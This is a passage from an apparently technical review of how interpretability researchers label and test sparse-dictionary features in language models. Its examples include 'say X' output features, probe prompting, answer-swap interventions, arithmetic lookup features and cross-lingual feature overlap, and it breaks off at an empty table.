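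They also compared labels based on activations with labels based on promoted tokens for 100 features whose labels had passed tests of both kinds. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example, and for another 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader idea than the texts did. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A label based on only activations or only promoted tokens would therefore miss something for more than half of these features.

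Some short labels are ambiguous. Neuronpedia has a feature labelled "say" that is active on the word "say". Another feature, from a larger dictionary on the site, is labelled "explanations of why", but it promotes "why" and suppresses "explanation" in several languages. Although the label doesn't indicate this, the feature may be active just after the word "explanation", when "why" is a likely continuation and a second "explanation" is not.

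A labelling model also tends to produce an answer when there is no good one. One label from Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a later variant with fewer instructions, consists of several hundred words of the labelling model's own reasoning. The reasoning covers ten peaks, including "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG", and several theories, but never arrives at a name. A shorter answer would have hidden the difficulty, because it would have looked like any other label. Birardi and Paulo avoid free-form naming by using fixed rules to assign labels based on how features behave on extra prompts.

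### Predicting activations and predicting effects

Researchers usually score a label by checking whether it helps a language model, called the judge, predict when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the common versions of this test. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Detection takes less compute because the judge only identifies which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

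Detection-style scores are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a model designed to have interpretable neurons, has GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron and then predict which of 20 new texts activate it. Half of the texts do, and these are sampled with more weight on strong activations. The new model scores 0.866 and an ordinary dense model scores 0.565, where chance is 0.5.

Fuzzing could help distinguish "8" from "say 8", because the marks for "say 8" should fall on the token before the digit. But none of the three tests measures whether the feature raises the probability of an 8, so a label can score perfectly on all of them and still be wrong about that.

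Testing whether a label describes a feature's effect on the model's output requires an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then saw the label and the three sets of text and picked the set that best matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. For Gemma-2 residual-stream features, the judge picked correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts, 56.5% with labels based on the logit lens, and 54.9% with labels based on the tokens whose logits changed most under amplification.

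On their test of activations, the order was reversed, and labels based on activating texts generally did best among the single methods. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. A label can pass this test while missing most of what activates the feature. Combining the kinds of evidence improved results on both tests, by 6 to 10 points for Gemma-2.

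High scores on one kind of test may even go with low scores on the other. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced a score for the effects of intervening on a feature, and found that it accounts for features that other methods miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the same paper also found a negative correlation between this kind of score and several scores based on activations. This is consistent with Arad and colleagues' finding that a feature's input and output scores are seldom both high. Selecting features by their activation scores may therefore discard many that deserve a "say" label.

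### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

A high activation score doesn't even show that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They drew 100 features from each dictionary, had a version of Llama 3.1 70B write and judge the labels, and compared the fuzzing scores. In many settings, especially with larger models, the trained and random networks had similar scores. As a control, they replaced the trained model's input with fresh noise at every token, and the scores fell to near chance.

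The random networks did well because they preserve information about which token they received. In one of them, a layer-20 feature is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. With a good description, it is easy to predict where a feature like this is active, but the labelling model doesn't always produce one. It labelled the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

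Heap and colleagues then found a difference between the trained and random models that the average score did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens (the entropy of the distribution). The spread increased with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels, as one would expect of abstract features.

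However, Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries fail to find learned features. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title emphasises the scores. They recommend running random baselines routinely and measuring abstractness separately.

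Labels based on the next token look vulnerable to the same problem, although Heap and colleagues did not test "say" labels. One feature in their random networks is active on the fragment "Pul", as in "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer". If the texts that activate it most strongly all happened to be about the Pulitzer Prize, the same ending would follow "Pul" in each of them. Neuronpedia's method could then label the feature "say Pulitzer", even though a network with random weights has no learned tendency to complete the name.

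## Testing a label where the same token is predicted for different reasons

Suppose a feature is active when a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The feature might promote the word "Austin", represent the city, or promote the names of capitals in general. All three would look the same on this prompt. To tell them apart, a researcher needs prompts on which they would behave differently, such as one where the model is about to write "Austin" for a reason unrelated to capitals.

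### Four prompts that separate three labels

The table shows what three idealised features would do on invented prompts, and none of the entries are measurements. "Say Austin" stands for a feature that promotes "Austin" and is active exactly when that word is coming, so both the promotion claim and the anticipation claim are true of it. "Say a capital" stands for a feature that is active when the text calls for the name of a capital, whichever capital it is.

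| What changes | Prompt | "Say Austin" | The city of Austin | "Say a capital" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Austin" comes next for another reason | The South by Southwest festival takes place in | active | active | inactive |
| "Austin" comes next but means something else | The actor who plays Elvis in the 2022 film is | active | inactive | inactive |
| The text mentions Austin, but another word comes next | Austin is a lively city, and many people want to | inactive | active | inactive |
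| Another capital comes next | The capital of the state containing Oakland is | inactive | inactive | active |

In the Elvis prompt, the word to predict is still "Austin", but it refers to the actor Austin Butler instead of the city. The prompt about the lively city still refers to the city, but "Austin" is no longer the word to predict. These two prompts are the most relevant to the claim about concepts.

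If the model doesn't actually predict "Austin" on the festival and Elvis prompts, an inactive feature there shows nothing. The researcher also has to check every token, because a feature for the city might be active on "Southwest" and not on the last word. If the feature is inactive just before the model writes "Austin" on the Elvis prompt, the anticipation claim is false, but if it is active, that is only one piece of evidence for the claim.

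Real features may not fit any of the columns. A feature that promotes "Austin" only in answers to questions about capitals would be inactive on all four prompts. The features that Ameisen and colleagues found on only some of their twelve "during" prompts may be similarly narrow.

Published tests cover some rows better than others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) addresses words that appear without the meaning they usually signal. It examines features that seem to represent reasoning but may only track words that are common in it. The study injects tokens into text and also measures how much each feature depends on a few tokens. It ranks tokens by the feature's mean activation on them, then calculates the share of the feature's total activation that comes from the top 30. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the features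 got more than half of their activation from those 30 tokens. The average share ranged from 40% in one layer of Gemma-3-4B to 71% in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, on different datasets.

A high share is a reason for suspicion but isn't conclusive. A real concept feature would also score high if people nearly always express the concept with the same few words, and so would a "say X" feature whose activity falls mostly on "is" and "the". Telling these cases apart requires deliberately changing the text, which is easier for one small family of prompts at a time.

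### Probe prompting on Gemma-2-2B

Birardi and Paulo automate this kind of comparison for Gemma-2-2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. Their method, probe prompting, starts from the attribution graph of one prompt, the seed:

1. Keep the features that together account for 95% of the influence on the output.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts in the seed and write four or five probe prompts about them. The probes keep the shape of the seed's sentence and vary its content, as in "A state in the United States is Texas".
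3. Measure each feature's activation at every token of every probe, and note where it peaks.
4. Summarise the results in a cross-prompt activation signature. It records how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, how spread out its activity is, and whether the peaks fall on content words or on function words such as "is", "the" and "of".
5. Use fixed thresholds to give each feature a role, and merge features with the same role and name into a supernode.

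A feature that peaks on one and the same token in at least 80% of the probes becomes a detector of that token, such as "Texas". The method checks the remaining features against the "Say X" rule. To pass, a feature must be in layer 7 or later, must peak on function words with a confidence of at least 0.90, and must satisfy

$$100\cdot\frac{\max_{\text{function}}-\max_{\text{content}}}{\max_{\text{overall}}}\ \ge\ 50$$

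where the three terms are its strongest activations on function words, on content words and on any token. A feature that reaches 60 on "is" can therefore reach at most 30 on a content word. Most features that fail become relationship features, if their activity is diffuse, or concept features. (Birardi and Paulo describe "Say X" features as belonging to the later half of the network, but layer 7 is only about a quarter of the way through this 26-layer model.)

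The method names a feature from the text around the token where it peaks. It searches forward up to seven tokens for a content word if the feature peaks on "is" or "the", and backward if it peaks on "of". For example, a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)".

Neither the role nor the name is based on which tokens the feature promotes. "Say (Austin)" describes where the feature is active, and the claim that it promotes "Austin" needs separate evidence. The search names a feature after whatever content word is nearby, so it would give the same name to a feature that only marks where an answer is due. The opposite error can also occur because the probes all have the same shape. A true "say" feature that peaked on "is" in every probe would count as a detector of "is".

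The thresholds seem to matter little, since moving any one of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. When Birardi and Paulo plotted the signatures, the "Say X" features formed a tight cluster in late layers. So there seems to be a real class of late features that peak on function words, but this doesn't show that the words in their names are right. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until a French list was added.

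### The feature that looks like a detector of "is"

On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is active only on "is". From that prompt alone, it could be a detector of the word. Its activations on the probes point elsewhere:

| Prompt | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | "is" 3.6 |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is" 26.3 |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government for a state is the capital city | "as" 17.0, "the" 20.9, "is" 29.9, "the" 62.9 |
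| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | none shown |
| A state in the United States is Texas | none shown |
| The state in which a city is located is the state containing | none shown |

The feature shows no visible activity on the four occurrences of "is" in the last three prompts, so it isn't simply a detector of "is". It is also inactive on the word "capital" itself, so it doesn't detect that word either. The method labels it "Say (capital)", and its strongest activation comes directly before "capital".

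Only the strongest peak comes immediately before "capital", although Birardi and Paulo describe all the peaks that way. After "serving as the", the text continues with "seat". The label could still be right there, because a feature depends on what the model has computed so far, and "capital" is a natural guess for the next word at that point. The activation of 26.3 in "The capital city of Texas is" is harder to explain, because the obvious next word is "Austin". A broader label, such as "say something about a capital city", would cover both cases.

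Two more kinds of prompt would help to decide whether a feature predicts the word "capital" or represents capital cities. In "The startup raised ten million dollars in venture", the next word is "capital" in its financial sense, much as the Elvis prompt leads to a different sense of "Austin". A feature that predicts the word should be active, and one for capital cities should not. In "The capital city of France is", the next word is "Paris", so a feature that predicts only "capital" should be inactive. The logit lens would show whether the feature promotes "capital", the names of capitals or both.

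A feature that the method names "Say (founder)" shows more clearly how a nearby word can mislead. It activates at 22.4 on the last word of "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", where the model is about to write a person's name. It reaches only 2.3 on the "is" in "The person who established a company is its founder", and its highest value before the word "founder" in any probe is 3.1. "Say the name of a founder" would fit these numbers much better than "say founder", but no rule that looks for a nearby word could produce that label, because the prompt ends at "by" and never contains the name.

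### The same features for Austin and Sacramento

Birardi and Paulo's data include the case in the table where another capital comes next. They compared the graph for Dallas with the graph for Oakland, where the answer is "Sacramento". The two graphs share 148 features, of which 119 got the same name in both and 29 got different names. Fifteen of the 29 were named "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph.

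Birardi and Paulo count these as appropriate changes, since each name fits its own graph. That is reasonable for reading a single graph, but "say Austin" does not describe what the feature does in general, because the feature is also active when the model is about to say "Sacramento". Since a feature's direct ranking of tokens is fixed, these fifteen features cannot directly favour "Austin" over "Sacramento" on one prompt and the reverse on the other. They may favour capitals in general, while other features determine which city, or they may do something else at the point where an answer is due. Switching them off on both prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. If they favour capitals, switching them off should lower the logits of both cities relative to words that are not capitals.

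Some names without "say" turned out to be too narrow as well. Four features went from "Texas" to "California" and three from "Dallas" to "Oakland". (The changes that Birardi and Paulo list as appropriate add up to 25, although their text gives 27. With the four that they call inconsistent, 25 gives the right total of 29.)

The pattern is not limited to Dallas and Oakland, which are an unusually similar pair. Across all pairs of US cities, 16.2% of shared features changed to a name that fitted the other graph, and in the other three subject areas tested, the share was between 9.9% and 16.5%. However, 55 features appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. If the model has true "say Austin" features, they should be among those 55.

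### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo test their groups by trying to change the model's answer. To turn an answer about Fort Wayne, Indiana, into one about Minnesota, they suppress the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplify the groups for Minnesota and its capital. By default they multiply the suppressed features by −2 and the amplified ones by 20. The model then writes about ten tokens with its attention free to change. They count the swap as a success if the answer changes from "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul".

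The experiment used four kinds of question: the capital of the state that contains a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a picture's painter. Each kind has three sets of groups, one for the entity in the prompt, one for the step in between (the state, for example), and one for the answer. One or more of these sets can be swapped at a time, which gives seven combinations.

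The first control is a set of random features from outside the relevant groups, matched to the labelled features in number and layer. The second is a set of the most influential features in each graph, whatever their labels, with just enough of them to match the labelled features' total influence.

| Question | Pairs | All three sets | Best fixed choice of sets | Best choice for each pair | Random features | Influence-matched features |
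| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The headline figures, in the "best choice for each pair" column, count a pair as a hit if any of the seven choices succeeds, at either the default strength or a strength tuned to that pair. The controls also get tuned strengths, but the random features get only three attempts per pair and the influence-matched features get one set, so the headline figures somewhat favour the labelled groups. The "all three sets" column doesn't have this bias. The labelled groups there still do better on every kind of question than random features at the default strength, whose comparable rates were 4.6%, 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0%, though the margin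 for painters is small.

In the control for capitals, random features hit 4.6% of the time per attempt but only 0.7% when Birardi and Paulo took the best of three attempts with tuning. These figures can't both be right if they use the same definition of a hit, because the best of three attempts cannot do worse than the average attempt. Even if each attempt hit different pairs, the total would be only about 14%, far below 72.8%.

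For founders, a separate comparison with the influence-matched features gives the labelled groups a success rate of 50.0%, not 41.7%. Only the labelled groups succeeded on 44 of the pairs, which fits a test on 90 pairs rather than the stated 132, so the 1.1% in the table probably comes from a smaller set. For painters, the comparison covers 56 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% and the influence-matched features on 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

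The labels contain information about which features lead to which answer, at least for capitals, authors and founders. They seem to be useful largely because they show which features to leave out. Adding the features for the character to those for the book and its author cut the hit rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. In a separate test, Birardi and Paulo tried to turn the answers for 49 other states into "Austin". Their groups succeeded for 40 states, a human-made grouping for 38, and the most influential features, used as one undivided set, for at most six. An earlier version of the test let those same influential features inherit the labels so that the method could choose subsets, and success was then between 63% and 82% for all but the smallest set.

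### What a hit leaves untested

The scoring accepts any one of three matches as a hit: the full answer, a first token that forms part of the answer, or any longer word from the answer. This is looser than the description in the main results, where a hit is the appearance of the first token of the right answer. The looser rule is meant to catch correct answers that arrive a little late or are spelled differently. But it also counts the swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies* as a hit, although the probability of "Claude" peaks at about 6% and "Georges" still dominates.

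Features that only promote "Sacramento" should easily pass even a strict version of the test when multiplied by 20, so passing would not show that the amplified features represent the answer. The swaps also don't separate the effects of the "Say X" groups from those of the semantic groups. For instance, to turn Colorado Springs into Detroit, Birardi and Paulo amplified both "Michigan" and "Say (Lansing)". If the model then writes "Lansing", we can't tell whether "Say (Lansing)" promoted a token, represented a city, or added little to the effect of "Michigan".

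A better test of meaning would swap only the "Say X" features and check what the model writes afterwards, such as whether it describes a city in California after a swap to Sacramento. Some existing continuations are suggestive. After the swap from Holden Caulfield to Katniss Everdeen, the model produced both "Suzanne", for Suzanne Collins, and the title *The Hunger Games*. But that swap amplified features for the book as well as the author, so the title could have come directly from the book features.

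Failed predictions can be more informative about a label than successful ones. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the features for Kansas, the model wrote "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas that is not the capital. They concluded that the Kansas group covers the state's cities and doesn't single out Topeka. Amplifying the "company" features in a swap from Windows to Oculus raised the probability of "Rift", a product name, to about 55%, while that of the founder's first name, "Palmer", stayed near zero. In both cases the features related to the right subject, but their scope differed from what their label suggested.

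The painter questions are the closest to the Elvis prompt, because their answers are first names and "Claude" has many uses besides Monet. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the features labelled "Claude" also push the model towards these other uses, which would partly explain the low hit rate. They did not test this by running the features on text about other people called Claude. They give two other explanations: the groups for the painter and the first name overlap, and 17% of the nodes in these graphs are error nodes, more than for any other kind of question. The low hit rate is therefore compatible with features that track the name regardless of who it refers to, but it is weak evidence for them.

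Suppressing an answer is much easier than producing one. With all three sets at the default strength, the labelled groups removed the original capital in 92.8% of pairs, and random features removed it in 83.4%. On the other three kinds of question, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. So a researcher who suppresses a "say Austin" group and sees "Austin" disappear needs a random control before treating this as support for the label.

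### Plotting a feature over 10,000 sums

In arithmetic, researchers can test a label on every sum in a chosen range, whereas with questions about capitals they must pick a few prompts and may miss the revealing ones. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" in which a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew an operand plot, a grid with a on one axis and b on the other that shows how active the feature is at the equals sign.

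The shape in the grid shows what the feature depends on. A line parallel to an axis means the feature depends on only one of the numbers. A diagonal line means it depends on their sum, since raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the sum constant. Regularly spaced dots mean it depends on the last digits. For prompts of this form, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active, so researchers don't have to infer a rule from the examples that activate it most strongly.

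In the worked example, 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the result. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, "_6 + _9". Ameisen and colleagues at first thought this feature covered every sum ending in 5. They call it a lookup table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of additions. It feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features represent a result of roughly 92. Together, the two paths lead to a feature for sums ending in 95, and to the answer.

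Both "_6 + _9" and "sum ends in 5" promote numbers ending in 5, so a label based only on promoted tokens would be the same for both. Changing the sum separates them:

| Sum | Answer | "_6 + _9" | "Sum ends in 5" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 + 59 | 95 | active | active |
| 37 + 58 | 95 | inactive | active |
| 36 + 58 | 94 | inactive | inactive |

The entries follow from the features' definitions. In the first two sums, the model is about to write the same number, and it gets there by different entries in the table. This is the row of the Austin table in which the same word comes next for another reason, and here it is possible to count how often the label goes wrong. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5. At most 200 of them combine a 6 and a 9, 100 in each order. In terms of the two probabilities that the anticipation claim requires,

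$$P(\text{answer ends in 5}\mid \text{"\_6 + \_9" active})=1,\qquad P(\text{"\_6 + \_9" active}\mid \text{answer ends in 5})\le 0.2$$

On these prompts, the label "say a number ending in 5" would correctly describe what the feature promotes, and a number ending in 5 always follows when the feature is active. But the feature is inactive before at least four fifths of the numbers ending in 5.

Interventions support the view that one path computes the approximate size and the other the last digit. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 weakened "_6 + _9" and the later last-digit features, but left the features for the approximate size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and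 colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing "_6 + _9" itself spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the approximate size was still available but the last digit was not.

### Why a lookup feature has to come before a sum feature

It might seem wasteful for a model to have separate features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 when it could go directly to "sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues show that it can't do this in one step. A feature's encoder adds up what it reads about the two numbers, and the feature is active if the total is above a threshold. With $g(a)$ for the contribution of the first number, $h(b)$ for that of the second and $c$ for a constant, the total is

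$$p(a,b)=g(a)+h(b)+c$$

For any numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$, it follows that

$$p(x,y)+p(z,w)=p(x,w)+p(z,y)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions and the constant twice. If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be as well. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

Take a feature that is supposed to be active when the sum is exactly 5. If it is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. So a feature that reads the two numbers separately can't pick out a sum. It can, however, pick out one combination of last digits. A later feature can then be active whenever any of the combinations for a given last digit is active, because it reads the results of the earlier step instead of the original numbers. (The order of the numbers matters for the same reason. A feature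 active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also have to be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless an earlier step had already combined the digits.)

A feature can promote a token without being about that token when it represents an intermediate step. The lookup feature, for example, promotes numbers ending in 5 because its step usually leads to one. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost none of the addition features represent the full answer until the very last layers. Before that, each feature pushes the output towards answers that fit its partial result. Ameisen and colleagues also caution that the transcoder may not divide the computation in the simplest way, so the model's own steps could differ somewhat from the features.

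### Additions in citations and astronomical tables

The operand plots cover only written-out sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that "_6 + _9" is also active in text with no plus sign, including journal citations and tables of astronomical measurements. A citation can involve addition because many journals publish one volume a year. For example, if the first volume came out in 1960, volume 36 came out in 1995, since 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the two numbers being added end in 9 and 6.

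Lindsey and colleagues took a citation where the model was about to write 1995 and replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features. The prediction changed to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8. Most of the effect seems to pass through the later sum and output features.

The intervention alone doesn't show that the model was adding. The "_9 + _9" features promote numbers ending in 8, so replacing a push towards 5 with a push towards 8 would give the same result. The stronger evidence is that the features for adding 6 and 9 were active before the intervention, in texts that look nothing like "calc: 36+59=" but all require adding a 6 and a 9. This suggests that these features represent a particular step of arithmetic across quite different contexts, which is more than "say 5" implies and also different from a concept of the number 5.

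A natural next experiment would be to make an operand plot for citations, keeping the journal the same and changing only the volume number. The "_6 + _9" features should be active for volumes 26, 36 and 46 and inactive for volume 37. To separate the addition from the year, a researcher could also cite a journal with a different founding date whose volume 37 came out in 1995. The model should still write 1995, but with the "_7 + _8" features active instead of the "_6 + _9" features. What leads the model to use addition for a citation remains an open question.

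## Testing a label where the meaning stays and the words change

Translation directly tests the claim that a feature represents a concept, because it changes nearly every token and keeps the meaning. A feature tied to the token "large" should be inactive when the next word in a French text should be "grand", whereas a feature for the meaning should be active in both languages. Rewording within a language, such as replacing "large" with "big", is a similar test but changes fewer tokens.

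This test can mislead when applied to a single feature. A feature that is active in English, French and Chinese may be responding to something other than meaning that the texts share, like a quotation mark or the point where an answer is due. If the feature is inactive in some of the languages, the model may still represent the concept, using a different feature in each language.

The dictionary's design can also turn a feature off. TopK dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. In an example from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a feature ranks 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG and 155th on a paraphrase. If the cut-off falls between those ranks, the feature is set to zero on the paraphrase, and the concept can seem to be lost when the feature has only dropped modestly in rank.

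### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark. The three attribution graphs have much the same structure:

1. Early features on the word itself respond to its meaning of small size.
2. At the last token, features in the middle layers respond to the request for an opposite. They seem to work by changing where attention looks, which the graph cannot show directly.
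3. Together these lead to multilingual "say large" features.
4. In parallel, features for an opening quotation mark in a particular language, along with other cues, activate output features for the right word in that language.

Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 had too little influence on at least one answer to stay in its graph. Anyone who compared only the graphs would wrongly conclude that these features were inactive in some languages. The remaining seven of the 27 were inactive on at least one prompt. The count also includes the features for smallness and for opposites, so we can't tell from it how many of the "say large" features work in all three languages.

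Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time. They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, at six times their normal activation. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The answer switched at about four times normal activation in all three languages. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, again from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

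The synonym experiment is the most informative test of the "say large" features. They weakened even though the language, the quotation mark and the need for an answer all stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that they only mark where a quoted answer is due.

### "Say large" and "say large in French"

Two kinds of output feature in the graphs could be labeled "say large". Multilingual features promote words for "large" in more than one language, while others promote a word in only one language, such as the Chinese word for "big". If a multilingual feature is active just before "grand", the anticipation claim is false for the token "large", because that token doesn't come next. The feature fits the concept claim better, because it stays active when the word changes. For the concept claim to hold, the feature would also have to be active in texts about large things where no word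 for "large" comes next.

The multilingual features often have a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on the language-specific output features than English answers do. Because a feature's direct ranking of tokens is fixed, "large" can rank ahead of "grand" even on the French prompt. Someone who labelled the feature from its top few tokens might see only English words and think it was specific to English.

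English also has an advantage. The English quotation-mark features promote "large" mainly by suppressing other features that would hold it back in English and promote it in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar default in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, with a method that needs no dictionary. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. When the successful translation was into English, copying at layer 16 made most outputs switch to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. At layer 17, the vector from the matching sentence began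 to work better than the unrelated one, so it was now carrying content. The choice of a particular non-English language came only at about layer 24.

A single direction in the residual stream reproduced the early switch to English, but no set of features from the sparse autoencoders did. The dictionary can therefore miss part of what determines the output language, and a graph built from its features would miss it too.

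### Overlap on translated paragraphs

One question about "small" could be a special case. To get a broader estimate, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. It is 1 if the two texts activate exactly the same features and 0 if they share none. Two texts with 20 active features each, 10 of them in common, score 10/30, or 0.33. Lindsey and colleagues calculated this score separately for each layer and pair of languages. They compared it with the score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features are active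 in almost any text.

Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, and the first and last layers were the most language-specific. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers turn the result back into tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, with an especially large increase for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

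Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same pattern by scoring each feature individually. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and let $p_l$ be the share of a feature's active texts that are in language $l$. The score is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. The average rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The middle layers were just as multilingual in a model trained without any English, so a shared space doesn't require English as a hub. The pattern was absent in models with only four layers.

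### What this means for late output features

Output features are most common in late layers, where features tend to be tied to one language, so many "say X" features will probably be inactive when the model is about to write a translation of X. A late feature labelled "say large" should probably be read as "say large in English" unless tests in another language show otherwise.

However, the overlap measure covers all features, and some late features indicate which language the text is in. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Replacing one language's set with another's made the corresponding word in the new language much more likely, though producing exactly the right word usually took further changes. These features reduce the overlap between translations, but they aren't "say X" features for any word. A researcher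 would have to measure "say X" features separately to find out how language-specific they are.

Rewording the answer raises a similar problem, because an attribution graph explains only the answer it was drawn for. A graph for "big" as the opposite of "small" doesn't explain "large", though both are good answers. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, had Qwen3-8B produce 500 different answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They grouped the answers once by meaning and once by how strongly each transcoder feature in the prompt pushed towards the answer's tokens. Answers that formed clear groups by meaning did not always do so by mechanism, and the reverse was also true. Some of this mismatch comes from the measure, which counts direct pushes on particular tokens. One feature can push harder on "big" than on "large", so the two answers would differ even if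 exactly the same features were active. The result is a reason not to apply a graph for one wording to another, but it doesn't show that the model reaches the two words by different reasoning.

### Serbian in two scripts

Translation changes several things at once. Serbian allows a finer comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The tokens change, but the words, grammar and meaning stay the same. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a first study with 30 sets of sentences, found an average overlap of 0.58 between the two versions of a sentence, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

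*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger study by the same researcher, used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each came in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with public sparse autoencoders of 16,384 features per layer. The overlaps below were measured at the last token of each sentence and averaged over all the model's layers.

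| What differs between the two sentences | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Script only (Serbian Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

With about 20 features active in each sentence, an overlap of 0.39 means that the two sentences share about 11, while unrelated sentences share about 5. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The ordering was similar in Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B.

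*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, the same text in its native script and in Latin letters activated few of the same features at any layer. But the study looked only at features associated with particular languages, which are the least likely to be shared. Its Latin versions were also less natural than Serbian's, because many languages are rarely written in Latin letters.

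High overlap between sets of features doesn't guarantee that any one label is right, so Karne also tested the labels. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "political leaders". Such a feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it was not.

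| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
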